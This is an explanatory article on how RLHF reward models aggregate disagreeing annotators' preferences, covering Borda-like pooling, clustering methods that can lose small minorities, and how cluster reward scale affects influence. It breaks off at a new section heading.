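# Whose values survive when annotators are clustered before reward aggregation

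## What does a reward model do when annotators disagree?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model's behavior after it has learned to predict text. Annotators read pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, which scores responses, to these judgments and train the language model to produce responses that score highly. A common variant, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) observe in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that both methods often rely on the assumption that annotators have uniform preferences.

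In practice annotators disagree, but a reward model gives each response a single score that has to represent them all. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes fitting a reward model under disagreement as aggregation. It resembles an election in which the fitting procedure determines the voting rule, whether or not the developers had one in mind.

One proposed remedy is to group annotators with similar preferences into clusters, fit a reward function to each cluster, and combine the functions using weights. This can give minority views more or less influence than they would have in a pooled reward model fit to all annotators' comparisons, depending on how developers draw the clusters and set the weights.

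### From comparisons to a trained model

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If response a has reward r(a) and response b has reward r(b), the probability that an annotator picks a over b is

P(a over b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

The predicted chance that an annotator prefers the response with the higher reward depends only on the gap between the two rewards. Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives the higher one 73%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Fitting the model means searching for the rewards that make the annotators' choices most probable.

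The second stage changes the language model, called the policy, which is treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Training raises the policy's expected reward, minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the ideal result, in which a response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(β × reward). The number β sets how strongly training favors high-reward responses. When β is large, small differences in reward produce large differences in probability, so a minor distortion in the reward model can cause a major one in the policy.

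The Bradley-Terry formula treats disagreement between annotators as noise in their choices and assumes that they all share the same underlying rewards. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence against this assumption. In the study, 20 Malaysian participants judged three responses to each of 107 prompts, with three people rating each prompt and free to approve more than one response. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses each won approval from two of the three raters. The sample is small, and the researchers trained no reward model, but the pattern is hard to explain as a single best answer plus noise.

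*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines social media posts, each labelled by three crowdworkers as hateful, offensive or normal. The labels conflicted on 48.7% of the training posts. The crowdworkers also highlighted the words behind their decisions. When one chose "hateful" and another chose "offensive", the words they highlighted overlapped by more than half in 58% of pairs. The crowdworkers in those overlapping pairs seem to have noticed the same words but disagreed about whether they were hateful or offensive, although three labels per post are too few to rule out carelessness in any given case.

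### The clustered version

Clustering splits the procedure into four steps, and each is a decision about whose judgment counts.

1. Partition: developers sort annotators into clusters, by their judgments or by recorded traits such as age or country. An annotator who lands among people with different views will have little effect on that cluster's reward.
2. Fit: developers fit one reward function per cluster. Any disagreement left inside a cluster goes through the same averaging that a pooled model applies to everyone.
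3. Weight: developers multiply each cluster's reward by a number, the cluster weight, and add up the results. Some methods use a different rule in place of the sum, such as making the worst-served cluster's reward as high as possible.
4. Optimise: developers train the policy against the combined reward. How hard they push, and how probable each response was to begin with, affect how much of a cluster's preference shows up in what the model writes.

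Published methods combine the clusters in different ways. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviews one that maximises the minimum reward across groups, and others that maximise the sum or the product of the groups' rewards.

### An example with three clusters

Suppose 100 annotators fall into three clusters, A with 56 members, B with 30 and C with 14. For one prompt there are three candidate responses, x, y and z, and everyone in a cluster values them alike:

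| Response | Cluster A (56) | Cluster B (30) | Cluster C (14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| y | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| z | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Cluster A ranks the responses x, y, z. Cluster B ranks them y, z, x, and cluster C ranks them z, y, x. Assume that each annotator, shown a pair, always picks the one with the higher reward. The comparisons then come out as follows, where each entry is the share of annotators who prefer the response in that row to the one in that column:

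| | over x | over y | over z | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | – | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.12 |
| y | 0.44 | – | 0.86 | 1.30 |
| z | 0.44 | 0.14 | – | 0.58 |

A 56% majority of annotators ranks response x first, and x beats each of the other two responses head to head, which makes it the Condorcet winner. A pooled reward model nevertheless gives its highest score to y.

### Why the pooled model ranks by Borda score

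The totals in the last column are Borda scores. A response's Borda score is the sum, over all alternatives, of the share of annotators who prefer it to that alternative. Averaging the shares instead of adding them gives the same order. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a pooled Bradley-Terry model ranks responses in this order when comparisons are unlimited, every pair is equally likely to come up, and the reward model can give each response any score. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, showed that DPO follows the same ranking.

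The proof starts from the best fit, where no small change to a response's reward makes the model fit the data better. By calculus, this means that the total win rate the formula predicts for each response must equal its total win rate in the data, which is its Borda score. The predicted total rises with the reward, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward, and vice versa.

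In the example, fixing x's score at 0 makes the best-fitting scores about 0.26 for y and −0.77 for z. With these scores, the formula predicts that 44% of annotators would choose x over y and 68% would choose x over z, when the true figure is 56% in both cases. The two predictions are off by 12 points in opposite directions, so they still add up to the required 1.12. Three scores cannot reproduce all three head-to-head results at once, and the fit matches the totals but ranks y above x, although most annotators prefer x.

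Training passes this on to the policy. If the original model wrote each response a third of the time, the trained model would write y 47% of the time, x 36% and z 17% with β at 1. With β at 10, it would write y 93% of the time.

Nobody ranks y last, which raises its score. Cluster A's 56 members prefer x, but they rank y above z, and that still adds to y's score. Borda scoring thus favours broadly accepted responses. Halpern and colleagues note that it chooses compromises over polarising responses, and that critics have long complained that it rewards blandness. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a smaller example in which five people choose a colour. Three put blue first and red second, while two put red first and blue last. Red wins by 7 points to 6.

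Shirali and colleagues construct a case in which a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest mildly prefer medium-length ones. Medium-length summaries rank first, though no group feels strongly about them.

Pooling therefore serves some minorities better than a majority vote would. Cluster B has 30 members, and its favourite wins because both other clusters find it acceptable. Cluster C's favourite, z, comes last because few people outside the cluster rank it above anything except x. Borda scoring favours minorities whose first choice is most other people's second over those with unusual tastes.

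### When the majority does win

With only two responses, the Borda total has a single term, and the majority's favourite always scores higher. Kim and colleagues use this case to show how little the margin matters. If slightly more than half of annotators prefer one response, training without a penalty for drift from the original model puts all of the policy's probability on that response. A tiny shift in the population the other way would reverse the outcome completely. The penalty softens the result by keeping some probability on whatever the original model tended to write, but the majority's response still gains at the other's expense. Kim and colleagues' own proposal aims to give each group's favourite a probability tied to the group's size.

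According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects also apply majority rule before fitting the reward model. They collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice, discarding the size of the margin as noise. The reward model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win. In the example, x wins two contests, y wins one and z wins none, so cleaning the data this way changes the winner from y to x.

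The selection of pairs can also change which response gets the highest reward. The Borda result holds when all pairs come up equally often, and *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) cautions that it may fail when they do not. The general version of the theorem weights each alternative by how often annotators see it. x does 0.06 better than y when the opponent is x or y, counting a response's match against itself as a tie. y does 0.30 better than x when the opponent is z. The two effects balance when z makes up one sixth of the sampled responses. Below that share x has the highest reward, and above it y does, even if nobody's preferences change.

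Shirali and colleagues stress that this dependence on how alternatives are sampled remains even with infinitely many comparisons. They illustrated it with a Pew Research Center survey in which 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and people who named neither party, then ranked the answers. With evenly sampled alternatives, the Borda winner was "not too likely", which each group ranked only second or third. A modest change in how often each answer appeared as an alternative produced a different winner.

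For language models, the sampling shares are partly accidental. The model that generates candidate responses may phrase one answer in ten ways and another in two, and each paraphrase enters the comparisons as a separate candidate. A cluster can therefore fare worse because the model happened to write more versions of some answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others, but someone must first decide which responses count as similar.

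Other features of real training weaken the link to Borda further. A real reward model computes all its scores from one shared set of parameters, so it cannot set each score freely. Researchers have built cases in which every annotator prefers one response to another, but a fitted linear reward model scores the preferred one lower. The link also depends on the loss function, the quantity that fitting minimises. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) constructs alternative losses whose ideal solutions match other classical voting rules.

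Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, asked why RLHF works so well despite its apparent failures as a voting rule. According to the summary in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), their answer is that RLHF does respect pairwise majorities, and selects a Condorcet winner where one exists, if a single evaluator labels each comparison. Whether RLHF has these properties could therefore depend on how a company assigns its labelling work.

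Pooling is majority rule, as critics often complain, when there are only two responses or when the labels have already been reduced to a majority vote. With three or more responses and evenly sampled pairs, a majority's first choice can lose to a compromise, as cluster A's does.

### What comparisons leave out

Neither Borda scores nor majority votes reflect how much a choice matters to the person making it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students with college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which spares the majority a small annoyance but deprives poorer students of information they need to pay for college. An annotator's income affects the labels, but the reward model has no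 access to it. The researchers call such factors "hidden context" and include the annotator's identity among them.

They also proved that no method can always recover the population's average reward from such comparisons, however many it has. The example shows why. Weighted by cluster size, the average rewards are 0.68 for x, 0.63 for y and 0.50 for z. If cluster C valued z at 5 instead of 0.5, all the recorded choices would stay the same, but the average for z would rise to 1.13, the highest of the three.

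In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) show that when choices are noisy, a pooled reward model can prefer the option with the lower average reward. In their two-type example, 70% of users mildly favour an option, giving it a reward of 1 against 0 for the alternative, and the other 30% give it a reward of −M. If M is 10, the option's average reward is −2.3, but it still wins about 51% of comparisons, so the pooled model scores it above the alternative. Raising M to a thousand would not change that ranking. For a more general linear model with normally distributed data, they show that the pooled fit is a weighted average of annotators' preferences, and that a person's weight shrinks as their choices become more consistent. People who are nearly indifferent therefore get the most weight per head, and a small group with firm views has less influence than its share of annotators,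 even before anyone sets cluster weights.

These cases are constructed, and pooled models may do better on average than they suggest. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a theoretical analysis, finds that RLHF can produce a model nearly as useful on average as the best possible one, provided that the training comparisons come from the same distribution as the model's own outputs. If the distributions differ, some loss is unavoidable, but it stays moderate unless the difference is extreme. An average over all users can still be high when a group of 14% fares badly, so experiments that measure each group's outcome separately are stronger evidence about minorities.

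### What annotators are there to do

Whether any of this is a fault depends on why developers consult annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators that the technical literature tends to treat as one.

Under the first, extension, annotators apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. Coyne puts InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 project to train models to follow instructions, in this category. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened candidate annotators partly by agreement with the researchers' labels. On this view, an annotator who dissents has made a mistake, and the designers are free to overrule it.

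Annotators' judgments can also serve as evidence, either about a fact or about a community's standards. If the question is factual, such as whether a stated drug dose is correct, expertise should count for more than the number of annotators who agree. If it is about a community's standards, such as whether a phrase gives offence, developers need a representative pool and should keep the percentage of annotators who gave each answer, because they are trying to measure the spread of opinion. Coyne reads Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant as an instance of this evidence model, since its crowdworkers interpreted "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit.

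The third role is authority, in which annotators act like a small legislature and a judgment counts because of who gives it. Coyne's example is jury learning, a 2022 method that models each annotator individually and has the developer specify which groups should decide and in what proportion.

Cluster C's claim to weight depends on which of these roles annotators play. If they extend the designers' judgment, there is no reason to give C a weight of 14%, or any weight. If they are witnesses to a fact, C's weight should depend on how reliable its members are, and could be zero or nearly 100%. If they are witnesses to public opinion, 14% is the accurate weight, and any other is a measurement error. C's members are owed a proportional share only if annotators have authority, so the moral case for proportional weights rests on this third role.

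Coyne sets two conditions for annotators' authority: they must be a random or representative sample of the population, and the developer must have agreed to be bound by their judgments. A pool of crowdworkers recruited for low cost and quick availability does not meet the first condition, and a cluster's share of such a pool is little guide to what anyone is owed. Coyne recommends authority for politically contested questions, but accepts that a company may reasonably decide other matters by itself, such as its chatbot's tone of voice.

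Even where annotators do have authority, proportionality needs a further argument, because equals usually settle disputes by majority rule. Coyne notes that the losing side has more reason to accept majority rule when people vote on many issues and can expect to be in the majority on some of them. This defence fits clusters badly because their members judge alike across many prompts, so a small cluster that loses on one prompt is likely to lose on the next.

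## How are annotators sorted into clusters, and who gets lost?

Developers usually do not know which annotators belong to which cluster, although the worry about clusters that keep losing assumes they do. They have to infer the groups from the preference data. A typical dataset contains prompts, pairs of responses and annotators' choices, sometimes with an anonymous ID for each annotator, and less often with questionnaire answers about age, country or religion. Clustering methods define similarity differently, so one method can miss a minority that another finds.

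### Sorting by recorded traits

The simplest method clusters annotators by their answer to a demographic question. Even a tiny group gets its own cluster if the questionnaire lists it as an option. The method works only to the extent that people who share a trait also share preferences.

In *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2026) tested whether annotators' demographics predicted their labelling habits, using tweets that were each judged sexist or not by six annotators. They grouped the 348 annotators of the English tweets by habits such as how often they answered yes. None of gender, age, ethnicity, education or country was significantly associated with an annotator's group, and each group had roughly equal numbers of men and women. Sorting these annotators by gender would have produced two clusters with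 much the same mix of habits, so a model trained on either cluster would have been nearly the same as one trained on all the annotators.

Sorting annotators by a trait works better when the trait gives them a stake in the answer, as family income does in the Pell Grant example. Otherwise it makes more sense to sort them by what they chose.

### Sorting by choices

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, use a procedure called hard expectation-maximisation:

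1. Start with k reward models that differ from one another.
2. For each annotator, work out how probable each model makes that person's recorded choices, taken together. Assign the annotator to the model with the highest figure.
3. Refit each model on the choices of the people assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.

One test used 60 annotators simulated by GPT-4, half with one set of tastes and half with another. After four rounds, the procedure had sorted all of them correctly. But the two groups were the same size, and the number of clusters, k, was set to 2 in advance. A real minority is harder to find because it is smaller than the majority and the right k isn't known beforehand.

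Hard assignment puts each annotator entirely in one cluster, while a soft mixture splits each annotator between clusters according to how well each cluster's model fits their choices. Chidambaram and colleagues built a soft version for DPO, in which each cluster's model is a language model rather than a reward model. Suppose an annotator has made three choices. The first model gives those choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, which multiply to 0.336. The second gives 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, which multiply to 0.12. The algorithm multiplies each product by that cluster's current share of all annotators, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the two clusters have equal shares, the annotator belongs 74% to the first and 26% to the second. Each model then trains on everyone's choices, weighted by each annotator's membership in its cluster, and the cluster's new share is the average of those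 memberships.

If the first cluster holds only 20% of annotators, the same three choices give the annotator a membership of just 41% in it. Their choices fit the minority's model almost three times as well as the majority's, yet most of their data trains the majority's model. Six choices of the same kind would raise the figure to 66%. The calculation is statistically sound, since an annotator picked at random probably belongs to the larger group, but it means that members of a small group must supply more labels before the algorithm places them correctly.

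*MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) fits a soft mixture of reward models to data without annotator IDs. It divides each comparison, rather than each person, among the reward models, in shares that depend on the prompt. A penalty discourages any one model from dominating. The method can run on almost any preference dataset, but nobody can tell afterwards which people a given reward model represents, or whether the method has left some group out.

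### Sorting by distance

Another family of methods represents each annotator as a point and groups points that lie close together. The usual algorithm, k-means, picks k centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps. Which annotators count as similar depends on how the developer computes the points.

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, used k-means to cluster raters in a method they call PA-RLHF. They simulated 60 raters, of whom 20 preferred concise answers, 20 detailed ones and 20 technical, formal ones. The raters made 971 comparisons across 20 prompts. Each rater was represented by the average embedding (a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning) of the responses they preferred, combined with a measure of length. The researchers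 set the number of clusters to three and fitted a reward model to each. Accuracy at predicting choices rose from 46.9% with a pooled model to 67.9%, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

The gain in accuracy is large, but the experiment is weak evidence about minorities. The results table labels one group "majority" and the other two "minority", although all three had 20 raters, so group size cannot explain why the pooled model was more accurate for one of them. The pooled model also scored below chance overall, so it was an easy baseline to beat. The test set held a quarter of the raters, about 15 people, so the narrower gap between groups is based on roughly five raters in each. The group labeled "majority" had the highest accuracy under the pooled model, at 56.2%, but the lowest after clustering, at 63.5%. The researchers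 did not train a language model on the results.

The clusters matched the planted groups only moderately. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one, was 0.443. The silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the next nearest, was 0.199. It runs from −1 to 1, and values near 0 mean the clusters overlap. The researchers attribute these results to their groups differing in style, while the embeddings mostly capture meaning.

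In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) measure the distance between annotators by how much they disagree. For each pair, they compute Cohen's kappa, the rate of agreement corrected for chance, on the items both annotators have labelled. They subtract kappa from 1 to get a distance, then use k-means to cluster the annotators. The method needs no demographic data, but annotators must have labelled the same items. In PRISM, a dataset of 1,500 people's conversations with 21 language models, each prompt has a single annotator, so there is no agreement to measure.

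Mohammadi and colleagues faced a similar obstacle, because their annotators worked in groups of six and each group saw different tweets. They used three summary figures: how often a person answered yes, how often they agreed with the majority of their group, and how evenly they divided their answers between yes and no. These figures measure how strict people are, but not what they are strict about. Two annotators who each call 40% of tweets sexist may object to different kinds of tweets.

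### Too small for a cluster of its own

All of these algorithms need a value for k, the number of clusters. Belay and colleagues set it to the smallest number of annotators on any item, and prefer an odd number to avoid ties. With three labels per item, this rule gives three clusters, however many viewpoints the annotators hold. Others try several values and keep the one with the best silhouette score, or treat k as a setting to tune.

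Suppose the developer sets k to 2 in the three-cluster example. Clusters B and C disagree on only one of the three pairs, y against z, while A disagrees with B on two pairs and with C on all three. The best-fitting solution keeps A separate and merges B's 30 members with C's 14.

Setting k to 3 would not guarantee C its own cluster either. Suppose the annotators also judge one pair for a second prompt, on which A's members split 28 to 28 while everyone in B and C agrees. Hard expectation-maximisation tries to maximise the sum of the log-probabilities of the recorded choices. Separating C from B would raise this sum by 27.5, but splitting A in half would raise it by 38.8, so the third cluster goes to A. A large group that disagrees about one pair can therefore be split before a small group with its own ranking gets a cluster.

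A higher k would solve the problem for C here, but it requires more labels per annotator. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, derived a bound on the total loss from serving people with their cluster's model instead of their own. One part of the bound measures how badly people match their clusters, and it shrinks as k grows. Another part, which reflects errors in fitting the models, grows with k and shrinks with the number of comparisons per person, so a dataset with few labels per annotator can support only a few clusters. The mismatch is averaged over everyone, so the mismatch for C's members has a weight of 14%, however severe it is.

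The silhouette score can also favour the wrong number of clusters. For the Spanish tweets in Mohammadi and colleagues' study, it favoured two clusters (0.465) over three (0.349). But the two-cluster solution grouped people who called 7% of tweets sexist with people who called 89% sexist. One of the three summary figures measures how evenly a person divides their answers, so someone who nearly always says no resembles someone who nearly always says yes on that measure. The researchers overrode the score and used three clusters because they knew which difference they wanted to preserve, but a developer looking for unknown minorities would have had only the score to go by.

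### Outvoted inside a cluster

When C shares a cluster with B, the pooled model's problem recurs on a smaller scale. Everyone in the merged cluster ranks x last, and 68% prefer y to z, so its reward model ranks y first and C's favourite, z, second. Any weight the merged cluster later receives favours y.

Chakraborty and colleagues measured this kind of loss by fitting a single reward model to two simulated groups in different proportions. When the groups were equal in size, the model correctly predicted 70% of the second group's choices. This fell to 49% when the first group was twice as large, and to 42% when it was ten times as large. Most of the drop had therefore occurred by two to one, about the ratio of B to C.

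Belay and colleagues explicitly apply majority rule inside clusters. Each cluster gets one label per item, by majority vote where a majority exists, and in single-label tasks an additional annotator breaks ties. They tested the method on 40 datasets covering sentiment, emotion and hate speech in 18 languages, and report better classification than with a plain majority vote or a separate model for each annotator. But they scored the models' final answers against the overall majority's labels, so the results can show that clustering helps predict those labels but not whether other annotators' views survive.

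When each item has few annotators, one person's mistake can also become a small cluster's position. In Mohammadi and colleagues' English data, the cluster most likely to see sexism had 49 of the 348 members. With six annotators per tweet, its "majority" was often one or two people, and only 97 of the 342 test tweets had a usable verdict from it.

A model trained on one cluster can also exaggerate that cluster's views. Mohammadi and colleagues trained one language model per cluster, then trained each further with DPO on tweets where the clusters disagreed. Afterwards, the model for the strictest cluster called 95% of tweets sexist, although the cluster's members had called only 64% sexist. The rate for the most lenient cluster's model fell to 1.5%, compared with 21.5% for its members. The training pairs showed each model only where its cluster differed from the others, not how much it agreed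 with them. Adding examples on which all the clusters agreed largely corrected the exaggeration.

### When the responses never differ

An annotator can reveal a preference only if the responses on offer differ in the relevant way. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) tested whether responses differ along the two main dimensions of the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey. One dimension runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on economic and physical security ("survival") to an emphasis on personal autonomy ("self-expression").

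First, 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India saw responses chosen to differ along these dimensions. Preferences varied widely in every country. Then 21 language models answered the same prompts freely. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell on the secular, self-expressive side, a range that contained 41% of people's preference scores. Developers often collect comparisons by drawing up to four responses from a model. On average, only 15% of such sets included even one response on the traditional side, and 30% included one on the survival side.

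The researchers then tested whether models could learn these values from PRISM, which draws on 21 models and is the most diverse of the earlier open datasets. They replaced the human choices with those of an AI judge that always looked for the response closer to one chosen value, for instance the more traditional response, in effect simulating annotators who care about nothing else. Even so, models fine-tuned on these choices beat their original versions only slightly more than half the time. The researchers next had a model write four responses to each PRISM prompt together and told it to represent diverse values. When the judge chose among these responses instead, the win rate rose to between 70% and 90%. The judge makes mistakes, but both conditions used the same judge, so the difference comes from the responses.

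An annotator with traditional values who sees two secular responses will pick one for some other reason, perhaps because it is shorter, and a clustering algorithm will then group that person with others who like short answers. No choice of k can fix this. Zhang and colleagues used diverse prompting to collect Community Alignment, a new dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators. The method raised coverage of traditional values to 60% of sets and of survival values to 53%. It still relies on a language model to produce the range of values, so any views the model leaves out will remain missing.

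### What two-way choices cannot reveal

Even with varied responses, comparisons between two options can completely hide a division among annotators. Chidambaram and colleagues prove this with a case in which half of the annotators have one set of preferences and the other half have the exact reverse. For any pair of responses, if the first half choose a with probability p, the second half choose it with probability 1 − p, so a wins 50% of the time overall. A population with no preferences would produce the same data. If each person contributes only one comparison, recruiting more people does not help reveal the division.

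A choice among three responses can distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one. Suppose half of the annotators give a long, a medium and a short response rewards of 2, 0 and −2, and the other half give them −2, 0 and 2. Comparisons between any two responses split evenly, as they would if nobody cared about length. But when people choose among all three, the Bradley-Terry formula extended to three options predicts that only 12% will pick the medium response, compared with 33% if nobody cared. Chidambaram and colleagues draw on a 2012 theorem by Fox and colleagues that one choice per person among three or more options is enough to recover the full distribution of preferences. The theorem assumes unlimited annotators, sufficiently varied responses and rewards that are weighted sums of known features.

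The negative result is narrower than it may sound. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that two-way comparisons determine a mixture of two Bradley-Terry types over five or more items, except in a vanishingly rare set of cases. Four items are too few because they form only six pairs, while the mixture has seven unknowns (three free scores for each type, plus the size of one group). Five items give ten pairs for nine unknowns. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026), a review, distinguishes strict identifiability, which covers every possible population, from generic identifiability, which allows rare exceptions. Two-way comparisons fail the strict test but, for two types, pass the generic one. The proof assumes that the choice probabilities are known exactly, though. When two groups are nearly equal in size and have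 nearly opposite preferences, all the probabilities are close to 50%, and a real dataset would have to be very large to distinguish them from indifference.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested a population of this kind by simulating users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each simulated user made a single choice among phrases. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the best available model for each group.

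| Method | First personality (30% of users) | Its opposite (30%) | Third personality (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled DPO | 53.2 | 51.2 | 66.6 |
| k-means, choices between two | 54.4 | 54.7 | 58.4 |
| k-means, choices among three | 56.0 | 56.2 | 59.1 |
| Soft mixture, choices between two | 51.5 | 55.0 | 65.1 |
| Soft mixture, choices among three | 58.4 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
| Separate models with true groups known | 76.0 | 77.3 | 71.0 |

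The two opposed groups together make up 60% of users, but the pooled model serves the third group best, presumably because the opposed groups' preferences cancel out. Offering three options improves the soft mixture's accuracy for both opposed groups, but it remains about 18 points below what is possible when the groups are known.

The alternative is to collect many choices from each person and keep the IDs that link them. Shirali and colleagues also proved that without such information, no method can reliably rank responses by average reward. The number of choices needed depends on the number of types. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) gives an algorithm with a guarantee for a fixed list of items. When users outnumber items, the number of comparisons it needs from each person grows roughly with the square of the number of types. In RLHF data the items are responses,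 which seldom recur, so each person would likely need to make many more comparisons.

Existing datasets have few comparisons that can be linked to any one annotator. The median annotator made 19 comparisons in PRISM and 67 in Community Alignment. Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset has 169,352 comparisons by 115 people, but the public version omits who made each one.

### Do real annotators form clusters?

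k-means returns k clusters from any data, including a smooth cloud of points with no gaps in it. Evidence that annotators fall into distinct groups therefore has to come from elsewhere, and there is little of it.

Mohammadi and colleagues' three English clusters had a silhouette score of 0.43, which indicates moderate separation. The largest cluster held 64% of the annotators and called 44% of tweets sexist on average. The other two were smaller, one more lenient and one stricter. Cutting a single bell-shaped distribution into three would produce a similar pattern. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, people's scores on the two value dimensions also formed a single hump around the balanced position, although many people lay well away from it in every direction. If preferences are continuous like this, minorities are real but have no natural boundaries, so the algorithm sets the boundaries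 between clusters. Chidambaram and colleagues concede that preferences most likely lie on a spectrum, and defend discrete types as a standard approximation.

Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, tried clustering 21 annotators who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. A pooled reward model predicted 52.1% of choices correctly, and models for two clusters predicted 53.2% and 52.7%. All three are close to guessing, so these results are weak evidence about whether the clusters were real. They also report strong similarities between some annotators' learned profiles, up to 0.80 on a scale that ends at 1. But those profiles were only eight numbers long, and 21 random profiles of that length would contain about one pair that similar.

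Clustering also depends on individuals rating fairly consistently, and many do not. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compares the ratings that the same person gave to nearly identical material. In PRISM, 20% of such pairs received scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, 36% of similar pairs differed that much, but these came from only seven pairs of prompts, some of which differed in meaning. Among the pairs that the researchers judged equivalent, 17% were more than 30 points apart. A 15-point shift need not change which of two responses a person prefers, but an annotator whose ratings vary this much could be placed in different clusters at different times.

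In PluriHarms, the less consistent annotators rated prompts as less harmful than the more consistent ones did, by 13 points on average, and removing them changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Demographic, ideological and psychological measures explained almost none of the inconsistency, so developers cannot screen for it in advance. Clustering annotators by their harm ratings could therefore produce a lenient cluster that mixes people who hold a settled, permissive view with people who answer erratically. Asking each annotator to judge a few items twice would help distinguish the two groups, but the most widely used preference datasets contain few such repeats.

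## Does a cluster's weight decide its influence?

Developers need weights to combine clusters, and the obvious choice is each cluster's share of the annotators. In the three-cluster example, these weights give the same averages as before, 0.680 for x, 0.634 for y and 0.500 for z, so x wins. C's influence, meaning how much the model's behaviour would change if C's preferences changed, depends on both C's weight and the numbers that weight multiplies. Annotators may therefore have unequal influence, even though these weights appear to count them equally.

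### The unit of a fitted reward

Suppose C's rewards were all five times as large. C's members would still rank the responses z, y, x, and the cluster weight would still be 0.14. But the totals would become 0.680 for x, 0.746 for y and 0.780 for z, moving C's favourite, z, from last place to first. If C's rewards are multiplied by a factor of up to about 2.6, x leads. Between about 2.6 and 4.2, y leads, and above that z does.

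We can't tell from comparisons which factor is right. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the Bradley-Terry formula describes annotators who add random noise to the reward of each response and pick the higher total. The formula fixes the size of the noise, so rewards are measured in units of that noise. A cluster can therefore have large fitted rewards because its members care strongly, or merely because they answer carefully.

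Disagreement inside a cluster shrinks its scale too. Suppose every member of a cluster has a reward gap of 2 between two responses, but 20% prefer the opposite response to the rest. The cluster's favourite wins 73% of comparisons, instead of the 88% it would win if all the members agreed, and the fitted gap is about 1. This halves the cluster's influence in the weighted sum, even though its members' preferences are just as strong. If the members always agree and never choose the response they like less, as in the earlier example, the formula has no finite best fit. Widening the gap always improves the match with the data, so the scale depends on when training stops or on any penalty for large rewards.

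*Policy Aggregation* (2024) points out that doubling one person's reward function can change which policy has the highest total reward, and that observing people's actions cannot distinguish a reward function from a rescaled copy of it. It proposes applying voting rules to people's rankings of policies instead of summing rewards. *Social Choice with Changing Preferences* (2020) defends summing on theoretical grounds, deriving a utilitarian form of it from four conditions, but assumes that people's utilities are measured in a common unit. One condition requires the verdict to stay the same when everyone's utilities are multiplied by the same factor, or when one person's utilities all shift by a constant. It does not require this when only one person's utilities are multiplied.

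Developers can impose a common unit by normalising. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) scales each stakeholder's list of priorities to the same length before averaging, and acknowledges that averaging requires some common normalisation. The choice of normalisation can decide which option ranks first. In the example, rescaling each cluster's rewards to run from 0 to 1 keeps x first, with 0.56 against 0.47 for y. Scaling each cluster's three rewards to a length of 1 (so that their squares add up to 1) puts y first, with 0.561 against 0.550 for x.

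If C's members really lose five times as much from a bad answer, as students who need Pell Grants might, the sum should keep the factor of 5, because normalising it away understates their loss. Choices between responses cannot show how one person's gain compares with another's, so someone has to judge that.

### Weighting the labels instead

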